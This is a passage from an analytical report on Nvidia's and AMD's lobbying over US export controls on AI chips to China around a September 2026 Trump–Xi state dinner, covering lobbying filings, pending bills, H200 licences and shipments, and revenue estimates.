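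The two governments had been planning talks on AI for months. In July, four sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

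The summit produced a continuing AI dialogue and a plan for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. Mills wrote early on Saturday that the governments had agreed to discuss such a system. By that afternoon, they were saying they had agreed to establish a channel, a somewhat firmer commitment. A US official compared the idea to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped the two superpowers avoid misreading each other in a crisis but did not limit how many missiles either built. A channel for AI incidents would similarly not restrict which models either country develops or which chips Nvidia and AMD can sell.

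### Not scheduled, not raised or not reported

"Off the agenda" could mean that officials had not scheduled a discussion of chip controls, that nobody raised them, or that someone raised them and neither government reported it. The sources support some of these readings much more strongly than others.

There is reasonable evidence that American officials had not scheduled a discussion of easing the controls. Lutnick did not expect one, and Bessent did not list chips among the subjects of the preparatory talks. Talcott and Mueller (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi meeting light on substance*, on the day of the meeting, that the leaders were expected to discuss everything from trade to counternarcotics to AI. That range could include chip controls, and China may have had its own list of subjects to raise.

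No one in a position to know appears to have said that chip controls were not discussed in September. Greer made a statement of that kind in May, but Trump's comments the next day cast doubt on it.

The third possibility, that someone raised chips and nobody reported it, is hard to rule out. Trump and Xi spent much of three days together with their trade officials nearby, and Trump had apparently discussed Nvidia's chips with Xi on the previous visit. A preview by Sourabh Gupta, published on 4 September by the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, included "meaningful volumes" of H200 purchases by Chinese firms such as ByteDance and Tencent among the likely results.

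*Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (Rao, 2026) reports modest results: minor concessions on trade, more student visas and two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. If the leaders did discuss a large H200 purchase, it apparently didn't lead to anything they wanted to announce. Someone probably mentioned chips, but this is a guess based on how much time the two sides had.

### Why the subject may have been missing

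One explanation is that Washington treats chip controls as a security matter and keeps them out of trade talks. The Board of Trade's scope is consistent with that. It covers only non-sensitive goods, according to Commersant, a Georgian business outlet, and chips that need an export licence are unlikely to qualify. The AI dialogue is about the risks of AI systems, so neither of the new forums is an obvious place to negotiate over Nvidia's licences.

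But Trump's conduct doesn't fit this explanation very well. He had told Xi personally about the H200 decision and attached a 25% payment to it, and his commerce secretary called the offer an olive branch. Officials do not normally describe a security decision that way. Washington also eased an export control as part of a trade deal when it suspended the Affiliates Rule. Before the summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urged Trump to preserve American leverage on technology and not "trade strategic advantages for tactical stability", presumably because it thought he might bargain over the controls.

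The White House may also have wanted to avoid a fight with Congress before the November midterm elections. Talcott and Mueller reported that Republicans in Congress were warning Trump during the visit against overt friendliness towards Xi. His H200 decision had already angered some of them. Farm and aircraft sales are easier to defend to voters, and Commersant said the purchases China agreed to in May could help Trump in the midterms.

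This explanation is plausible, but no analyst seems to have offered it for the silence on chips in September, and the dinner is evidence against it. Worries about awkward conversations had nearly kept Huang off the Beijing trip in May, but in September the White House seated him and Su at the leaders' table and released pictures of them there. If it had been nervous about being linked with chip sales to China, it could easily have seated them elsewhere.

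The most directly supported explanation is that Beijing was itself restricting purchases of the chips on offer. Lutnick gave this as his reason for expecting no further easing, and Trump had said in May that the Chinese "want to develop their own". After the Beijing summit, the consultancy Trivium China similarly concluded that getting Washington to ease its chip controls no longer seemed to be a top priority for Beijing. It argued that American controls even help China become self-reliant by pushing Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers.

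Beijing was still objecting to the controls, however. In the days before the May summit, its commerce ministry attacked the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would tighten controls on chipmaking machinery and press the Netherlands and Japan to match them within 150 days. The Next Web reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, called such measures "malicious blocking and suppression". A country that wants to make its own chips has good reason to care more about that machinery than about the H200. The restrictions on H200 purchases therefore help explain why Xi might not have asked for more of Nvidia's chips, but if he did not raise export controls at all, there was probably another reason as well.

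That reason may have been the wish for a calm visit. Gupta thought the American side mainly wanted to keep the relationship stable and predictable and avoid escalation. He thought the Chinese were willing to go along with this but would have preferred more substance. Analysts quoted by CBS News saw some value in a modest outcome, because the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had found the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted" in May too, after many people expected it to be a priority.

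Yet Xi raised Taiwan, a more dangerous subject than chips, and according to Xinhua he asked Washington to change its wording on the issue, which it has long resisted doing. A general preference for calm can't by itself explain why he would raise that and leave out export controls. Beijing's own restrictions help explain the choice. Xi could make only a limited number of difficult requests during a friendly visit, and getting more Nvidia chips was probably not a high priority.

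The silence in the official accounts is therefore weak evidence about whether Huang and Su were lobbying. American officials had no plan in September to loosen the rules further, and by November Bessent was saying of the chip curbs that "we just need them enforced", according to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the companies were pressing Washington for looser rules at the summit, they do not seem to have got them. But a company with unused licences has more reason to ask Trump to persuade Xi to let Chinese companies buy its chips than to ask for new rules. That request could have come up in a conversation about trade without anyone mentioning export controls.

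## What Nvidia and AMD asked for in public and through lobbying

By the time of the dinner, Huang had spent more than a year arguing for AI chip sales to China in interviews, at think tanks and on Capitol Hill, while Nvidia lobbied Congress and several government departments on export controls. Su had said far less in public, though AMD spent nearly as much as Nvidia on lobbying in 2025.

### Whether the controls protect Huawei

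Huang argues that export controls have protected Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. By his account in Semafor, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from around 90% to zero by April 2026. In a CNBC interview the next month, he said Huawei and its Chinese rivals had grown while the restrictions were in place, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Every sale Nvidia loses to these companies gives them money for research and another customer to learn from.

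Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, gives this argument some support. He thinks the 2022 controls may have caught China off guard, but that China has since built up its own supply chain for advanced chips and grown more confident in it, Newtalk reported, citing the South China Morning Post. Chan was trying to explain why chip controls had not come up at the September summit, which he found odd because Xi had often raised them with President Biden.

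The same article reports that on 25 September Greer confirmed that the week's trade talks had excluded all export controls involving national security. He ruled the subject out more firmly than Lutnick had, but only for the trade talks, not for everything Trump and Xi said to each other.

Supporters of the controls reply that China's main shortage is computing power and that every chip Nvidia sells there eases it. China can build data centres and power plants quickly because it faces less political opposition, and Semafor called advanced AI chips the "missing ingredient". In December 2025 Huang told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that China had twice as much energy as the United States, but that "we're generations ahead on chips", according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate* (Combs, 2025). He meant this as a warning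 against complacency, but it also supports the case for controls, because if China has plenty of power and much worse chips, its AI developers need better chips most.

The strength of Huang's argument depends heavily on how many chips China can make for itself. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips a year and Chinese factories can make only 500,000. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would sell all of them whatever Nvidia did, so another 500,000 from Nvidia would double China's supply without reducing their sales. If the factories could make 2 million, Nvidia's chips would mostly replace Chinese ones, and Huang's argument would be much stronger.

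Those figures are invented, but the real ones seem to have been closer to the first case, at least in 2025. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chinese production has probably grown since then.

Chinese companies have also gone to a lot of trouble to use American chips. The New York Times investigated Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they ultimately served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba, according to *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026). Nvidia replied that it does not support diversion of its products and sells only to well-known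 partners. Companies satisfied with Huawei's chips would have had little reason to spend so much on Nvidia's abroad.

### Whether China would refuse weaker chips

Huang also says that Nvidia must offer China competitive chips because China will not accept degraded ones. The H20's sales fit this claim, at only about $50 million in the last quarter Nvidia had reported before his December 2025 remark, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*.

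But some members of Congress thought even the H20 was too powerful to sell to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 that Chinese companies training AI systems on H20s would be a "strategic threat" to the American technology sector, S&P Global reported. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, takes a position between Moolenaar's and Huang's. He told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the United States should keep its most advanced chip from China but sell less powerful ones.

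The H200 was a fair test of Huang's claim because it is an ordinary Nvidia product, not a weakened one. If poor performance had been the main obstacle, Chinese companies should have bought many H200s once Washington allowed it, but Beijing restricted those purchases too.

Huang could answer that the H200 was no longer competitive either, since Nvidia had newer Blackwell chips by then. He may already have been thinking this way. Senator Mike Rounds said that Huang's December meeting with Republican senators covered both the H20 and Blackwell (Reilly, 2025, *Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators*). This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because if each Chinese refusal is a reason to offer a better chip, the United States ends up offering Nvidia's best one.

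### Whether sales keep China on American technology

Huang's remaining argument is about software. Developers write programs for a particular company's chips, and many AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and money, so a developer who starts with Nvidia tends to stay. Nvidia fears that Chinese developers will get used to Huawei's chips instead and adapt their AI models to them. Anyone can download many of those models, so customers in other countries may then have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too.

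This argument assumes China will let its developers stay dependent on an American company, which it may not do. Beijing has been pushing them towards domestic suppliers, and it can keep doing so while buying just enough from Nvidia to cover the shortage. In that case, the sales would help Chinese AI companies for a few years and leave the United States with little lasting influence. The controls also have not cut Chinese developers off from Nvidia's software, because companies such as ByteDance already use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

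Still, this is the hardest of Huang's arguments to dismiss, because nobody will know for years which chips developers in other countries settle on.

### What Su has said

Su has made a milder version of the same case. She told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that export controls matter for national security, but that other suppliers would step in if countries could not get American technology.

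Huang wanted better export terms, while Su was ready to accept the ones on offer. On 3 December 2025, Huang was in Washington objecting to the idea of selling China degraded chips. The next day, at a conference in San Francisco, Su said that AMD had licences to ship some of its MI308s, which it had designed to fit the American limits, and was prepared to pay the government its 15%.

AMD has good reasons to be quieter than Nvidia. It sells far fewer AI chips and has tended to get the same treatment without leading the argument, as in the January 2026 rule. It also gains little from keeping the world's developers on CUDA, which belongs to its main competitor.

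### Huang's day in Washington

After seeing Trump on 3 December, Huang met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He told reporters beforehand that Nvidia supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", Brown reported.

Most of the Republicans who attended would not discuss the conversation. Rounds called it healthy. When a reporter asked whether Nvidia's interests fully matched national security, Rounds did not answer directly, but said the company understood that controls were important and would love to compete in China again some day. John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped the meeting. "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source", he said of Huang, though he didn't blame Huang for wanting more money. The committee's Democrats were not in the meeting. Elizabeth Warren, the most senior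 of them, accused Huang of lobbying Republicans "in secret" and called for him to testify in public.

The same day, news came of a victory for Nvidia: lawmakers had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, which attracts other measures because Congress passes it every year. The act would have made Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government had reported in September that supporters said the act would ease shortages at home. Nvidia objected that it would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips.

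Nvidia had opposed a bill requiring that Americans come first, and Congress dropped it on the same day that Huang told reporters they should. Six weeks later, BIS put a similar condition into the H200 rule. BIS can relax that condition without a vote in Congress, so it is less of a threat to Nvidia, whose chief executive can call the president.

It is hard to say how much Nvidia's lobbyists influenced the outcome. The White House also opposed the bill, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Republicans may have been following Trump, but Huang had been talking to him too.

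### What a lobbying report contains

US law requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their lobbying spending and issues every quarter. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million in the first three months of 2026 and listed five broad subjects: trade, energy, labour and competition, the computer industry, and defence. Under trade, it named three bills on AI chips, the coming defence bill and changes to the export rules. It said its lobbyists had contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and two other White House offices about these trade issues.

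Nvidia also had to name its lobbyists and any senior government jobs they had held. Two of the five lobbyists had worked in the first Trump administration and two for Democratic officials. One of the former Trump officials had also been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican who used to chair the House committee that handles export controls.

The form did not require Nvidia to divide the $1.29 million among the five subjects, so some of it may have been spent lobbying on electricity supply or workforce training. Nvidia also did not have to name the officials it contacted or say whether it wanted a bill to pass. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants powerful chips kept out of China, reported lobbying on the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

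Lobbying reports may omit people who persuade officials on a company's behalf, because an employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the company. Neither Huang nor Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, is among the five people Nvidia named. Yet people quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) said Teter led an aggressive effort to sell more chips to China and spoke to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. If they are right, Nvidia's reports reveal little about some of its most important lobbying.

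### What the companies spent

Nvidia came late to lobbying, spending $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Its total for 2025 was about seven times that for 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which implies roughly $700,000 for 2024. AMD has lobbied for longer and had spent about $34.8 million since 2003, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying. That is roughly $1.5 million a year.

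The table gives the amounts for the next five quarters. They come from the companies' own reports, including AMD (2025) and AMD (2026), and from summaries of those reports in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and by the data company Quiver Quantitative. Nvidia's figure for early 2025 is its annual total minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Nvidia | AMD | Chip policy at the time |
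|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $990,000 | $590,000 | Biden's last chip rules, covering many countries |
| April–June 2025 | $620,000 | $1.1 million | H20 and MI308 need licences |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million | $1.47 million | Licences promised, 15% deal announced |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million | $1.67 million | GAIN AI Act dropped, H200 allowed |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | $990,000 | H200 and MI325X rule takes effect |

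AMD's lobbying spending for 2025 totaled about $4.8 million, compared with $4.97 million for Nvidia. The companies use different legal definitions of lobbying, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but AMD was clearly doing its own lobbying, though Su said little in public.

Nvidia's lobbying spending is a poor guide to how hard it was trying to change the government's mind. It reported its lowest quarterly amount of 2025 for April to June, when it had lost H20 sales to China and most needed a reversal. It got one by mid-July, and its spending then tripled. Huang's access to Trump probably mattered more than the lobbying budget of $4.97 million, an amount Nvidia took in as revenue about every 15 minutes in early 2025.

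Nvidia spent some of its lobbying money on matters unrelated to China. It fought Biden's last rules, which restricted exports to a wide range of countries, until Trump dropped them in May 2025.

Nvidia spent another $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. For the third quarter, which ended six days after the dinner, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The increase is not evidence of a push on China, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell chips and all three companies faced possible new AI laws and public anger over data centres.

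CBS News gave a much higher figure for Nvidia's campaign, $10.5 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace $3.7 million of it. Double counting is a common source of inflated totals, because outside lobbying firms report what clients pay them and clients are supposed to include the same payments in their own totals. It is unclear whether that explains the gap.

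### Donations and a dinner in Florida

Companies report political contributions separately from lobbying. Nvidia's political activity policy allows it to support campaigns, candidates and causes, and requires it to report these contributions twice a year. By August 2026 the company was setting up a political action committee, which collects donations from employees and passes them to candidates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. In a 2026 resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of faith-based investors, some shareholders urged Nvidia to expand its lobbying disclosure and pointed out that Intel and Qualcomm already report what they pay trade associations for lobbying.

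In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended an earlier dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where places cost $1 million. The government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence on the day NPR published its story, so if the dinner had any effect, it delayed the restriction by a few days.

### The bills before Congress in September 2026

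After the GAIN AI Act failed, its supporters turned to other bills. By the time of the state dinner, the most important was the AI OVERWATCH Act, from Brian Mast, the Republican who had mocked Huang on television. It would give lawmakers 30 days to review and block sales of important chips to countries including China and Iran. Under existing law, the administration can license such sales without asking Congress.

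In July 2026 lawmakers added the act to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article published on a small AI news site six days after the dinner, says the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the act. This is consistent with the companies' own reports from early in the year, which named both the act and the defence bill as lobbying subjects (AMD's report is summarised by Quiver Quantitative).

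This gave Huang and Su something to ask Trump for that did not involve Xi. The president can threaten to veto a defence bill or press Republicans to change it, and the White House had opposed the GAIN AI Act the year before.

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. In August 2025, Nvidia argued publicly against building kill switches or hidden access into chips, measures that would go further than the bill's location checks. AMD reported lobbying on the bill from the third quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, but did not state its position in the report.

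The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for remote access, for example when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Nvidia named the bill in its report for that quarter. The company has an interest in the outcome because data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers buy large numbers of its chips.

### What lawmakers said about the guests

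Before the summit, Warren warned that corporate profits might override national security and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table, Mills reported. She did not name Su. Her complaint was about the talks, so Trump could have given her that assurance and still seated Huang across from him at dinner.

Republican critics had mostly raised their objections before the dinner, and those objections were about policy. Kennedy and Mast both objected to chip sales. Kennedy questioned Huang's objectivity in December 2025, and Mast mocked Huang the next month, when a House committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Huang had also attended presidential events before, so his presence at this one was not new to them.

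### Pressure without the dinner

There is strong evidence, independent of the dinner, that Nvidia was pressing the government to allow chip sales to China. Huang argued for those sales in public, discussed export controls with Trump in person and made his case to the senators who oversee those controls. Nvidia opposed a bill that would have limited the sales, and it paid lobbyists to work on several other bills.

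A reader of that record might reasonably be 95% sure that Nvidia was pressing for sales in 2026. Huang's presence at the dinner would raise that to 96%, assuming, as before, a 90% chance that he would attend if Nvidia was pressing for sales and a 71% chance if it was not.

The evidence against AMD is weaker than the evidence against Nvidia. AMD spent about as much and lobbied on the same main bills, but Su asked for less, and AMD did not state in its reports what it wanted from Congress. Mills's article is the most direct evidence that AMD was trying to weaken the controls in September, but a better source for this claim would be useful.

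## Licences, shipments and revenue: what was holding up the sales

Washington had licensed the H200s, but Beijing was restricting purchases of them, so Xi could do more than Trump for Huang's sales of the chip.

### The route of an H200 order

If Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, wanted to buy 10,000 H200s, the sale would first need an export licence from BIS naming Tencent as the buyer. The US government began allowing limited H200 sales to particular Chinese customers in February 2026, according to iNews24. By May it had approved ten companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

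TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan. Under the January rules, the chips then go to the United States, where the importer pays the 25% tariff and an independent laboratory tests a sample. The tariff on a chip valued at $30,000 is $7,500. The US government keeps that money even if Beijing refuses to let the chip in.

Tencent also needs permission from China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Hong Kong summary of a Financial Times report. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described a Chinese system much like the one BIS had set up in the US. The chips then have to clear Chinese customs before Tencent can install them in a mainland data centre.

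Even a company with permission might have to keep most of its chips outside mainland China. Chinese regulators told companies that they could send H200s to Hong Kong and use them there, now財經 reported. But Hong Kong has too few data centres to take large numbers of them, and the companies had doubts about its power supply.

Each order needs the consent of both governments, so Nvidia can sell only as many chips as the stricter one allows. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. If that was right, and Washington had licensed 750,000, more US licences would not have increased sales.

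### How many chips had arrived

Two accounts published in the weeks before the dinner seem to conflict. On 19 August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. On 19 September, Stan wrote that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

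Both accounts can be largely right. The licences allowed sales of up to 750,000 chips, or 75,000 for each of ten buyers. ByteDance and Tencent had received a total of 20,000, which is 2.7% of that limit. Customs officers could have let those two deliveries through while holding up nearly everything else.

Later evidence supports the Financial Times report. Reuters could not verify that report at the time, according to 中财网's *英伟达H200芯片小批量入华 字节腾讯各获万片* (2026). By early November, a Reuters source was saying that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months.

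The ceiling per company is less certain. The Financial Times put it at 100,000 chips, not 75,000. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures from US licensing records that fit neither ceiling. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Approvals for all buyers from December 2025 to May 2026 totalled 879,000 chips, including some from AMD.

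The choice of ceiling hardly matters, because the 20,000 chips delivered by August were 2.3% of the committee's total and 2% of what ten companies could have bought at 100,000 each.

The licensing records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Kessler had a reason to stress how few had arrived, because many members of Congress disliked the policy. But he was probably right, since the first reported large deliveries came a few weeks after he spoke.

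| Date of report | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2026 | "Very small quantity" | H200s that had reached mainland China and Hong Kong | Quaggin |
| July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | H200s that Beijing might approve in total | AsiaOne, citing The Information |
| 19 August 2026 | About 10,000 each | H200s received by ByteDance and Tencent | Deccan Chronicle, citing the Financial Times |
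| 19 September 2026 | Up to 75,000 each | US ceiling for about ten Chinese buyers | Stan |
| 6 November 2026 | About 600,000 | H200s in storage in Hong Kong | AsiaOne |
| 19 November 2026 | 879,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved, December to May | AsiaOne |

### What Nvidia stood to gain

The revenue at stake depends on the price of an H200. AsiaOne reported that a server with eight of them was on offer in mainland China at the end of October for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), or more than $110,000 per chip. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) cites a lower price from a Chinese university's procurement result of 21 October, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. But chips are scarce in this market, and much of the money probably goes to middlemen.

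The eight-chip server had cost about a third as much a year earlier, or roughly $37,500 per chip. That price includes the rest of the server and the seller's profit, so $30,000 is a reasonable guess at what Nvidia receives for each H200.

If ten buyers could take 75,000 chips each and had received 20,000 in total, 730,000 remained. Selling those would bring Nvidia about $22 billion at $30,000 each, about $18 billion at $25,000, or about $29 billion at $40,000.

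This estimate assumes that Chinese companies wanted their full allowances and that Beijing would allow the purchases. The first assumption is plausible, since prices were unlikely to have tripled if buyers could get all the H200s they wanted, but the second is doubtful. If Beijing stopped at 200,000 chips, the remaining 180,000 would bring in only $5.4 billion. On these figures, China's limits were costing Nvidia more than $16 billion in sales.

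Nvidia could do without the $22 billion that the H200 sales would bring in. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $22 billion every 17 days. The H200 sales would also be a one-off unless Washington issued more licences.

China had mattered more to Nvidia in 2025. Besides taking a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, the company told investors it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

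Sales recovered somewhat in the quarter that included the dinner. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was about 2% of the company's revenue. If the $2.4 billion came entirely from H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them, which is consistent with eight companies receiving 10,000 each. Even that would be only about a tenth of the 750,000 ceiling by late October.

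Nvidia also had a large stock of chips that it couldn't deliver. In August, the Financial Times put its stock of H200s at about 500,000, mostly reserved for Chinese customers. At $30,000 each, those were worth $15 billion. If the figure was accurate, when Huang went to the dinner, Nvidia was holding chips worth more than a month of its 2025 revenue, and Xi's government could allow their delivery.

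That comparison is with Nvidia's revenue of $130.5 billion in its 2025 financial year, which ended in January 2025. By the autumn of 2026, the company was taking in $15 billion about every 12 days.

In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, though this number should be treated with some caution. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales to China, so Nvidia presumably still owned most of them. If they had passed through the United States as the rules require, the tariff could have been $4.5 billion, even though Beijing had not agreed to admit them.

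If Beijing never admits the chips, Nvidia may have to sell them elsewhere or write them off, as it did with the H20. It doesn't seem to have taken a large charge by 25 October. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% the quarter before. A charge of $4.5 billion would have cut the margin by nearly four percentage points.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Colette Kress, who was briefly interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).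 Nvidia may have seen no point in adding to the chips already in Hong Kong.

Chinese companies were also ordering Nvidia products other than the H200. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, well above the estimate for the remaining H200s. Customers can cancel orders, and Beijing could restrict these cards too. But if the sales go ahead, Nvidia will have a strong interest in persuading Washington to keep its current limits unchanged.

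### What AMD stood to gain

AMD had much less at stake. It reported an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025 and no MI308 sales to China in the third. In November 2025, Su told investors that AMD was still assessing demand, according to TrendForce. The company had partly finished chips ready in case the market opened.

The Chinese market opened slightly in the last quarter of 2025, when AMD (2026) reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China, just under 4% of its revenue. The company also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge because it could now sell chips it had written off. That reduced the net cost of the export controls for the year to about $440 million.

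The MI308 sales were not very profitable on their own. AMD attributed $430 million of gross profit to the sales and the reversal together. Without the reversal, gross profit was about $70 million, or 18% of the sales, compared with more than half of revenue for AMD as a whole. AMD's sales to China that quarter mainly recovered money it had already counted as lost.

In February 2026, AMD forecast that MI308 sales to China would fall to about $100 million in the first quarter. It gave no figure for China in its next two quarterly forecasts, including the one published in August, seven weeks before the dinner (AMD, 2026). Since AMD had included a figure as small as $100 million in February, it probably didn't expect much revenue from China in those later quarters.

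AMD's business was growing quickly without China, and Anthropic was one of its big new customers. In the third quarter of 2026, when the dinner took place, AMD's revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion, and it forecast about $17 billion for the next quarter, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). Repeating its earlier $390 million in quarterly China sales would have added about 3% to the $13.4 billion.

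Su may have cared more about future sales in China, perhaps of the more powerful MI325X, because it is a large market and AMD is trying to catch up with Nvidia. But judging by AMD's accounts, she had a much weaker financial motive than Huang to raise the subject that evening.

### Why Beijing held back

Beijing's best-documented motive is to protect Chinese chipmakers. The Financial Times reported that officials wanted companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland to support domestic producers. The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases for training AI models but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running them.

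This division makes sense if Beijing wants Chinese AI companies to keep up while its chipmakers improve. Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200, which is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. Letting in a limited number of H200s helps companies such as ByteDance train better models, while Huawei and its domestic rivals keep the customers who need chips to run models.

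Chinese officials also worry about depending on the United States. Washington has changed its rules so often that a company building its data centres around the H200 cannot be sure of getting more chips. Huang's argument that sales would keep China on American technology gives Beijing another reason to limit them.

Security suspicions have also helped hold up sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, hidden features that could let an outsider control a chip or get at its data. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The American requirement to send H200s through the United States for testing is unlikely to have reassured Beijing. But if Chinese officials had thought the danger was serious, they probably would not have let two of the country's most important technology companies have 10,000 chips each.

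Beijing may also have been holding back approvals as a bargaining tool. Trump had taken political risks to offer the H200, and his government collects a tariff on each one, so Xi could easily have pleased him by promising in Washington to buy more. Neither government announced such a promise, and in November Beijing still had not approved imports on a large scale. The simpler explanation is that Xi's government wanted the limits for their own sake, though he may have been waiting for a better offer.

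### What each president could offer

At the dinner, Huang therefore had good reason to court Xi as well as Trump, and also Zheng Shanjie, whose planning agency approves the purchases.

Trump's direct power was over Nvidia's newer chips. Washington had not licensed Blackwell chips for sale to China, though servers containing them were offered for sale there at more than 20 million yuan, over three times the price of an H200 server. Chinese companies were also using Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, as Pao described, and Washington could restrict that use.

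Nvidia could not legally sell Blackwell chips in China without US permission, whatever Xi wanted. Even that permission might not have been enough, because Beijing could have limited those imports too.

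## US chip policy in the ten weeks after the dinner

Washington does not seem to have loosened any of its limits on AI chip sales to China in the ten weeks after the dinner, when any benefit to Nvidia or AMD might have appeared. It tightened its rules on remote access during that time, and Huang lost his job and got it back. He testified before a Senate committee on 3 December, exactly ten weeks after the dinner.

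### Licences and bills

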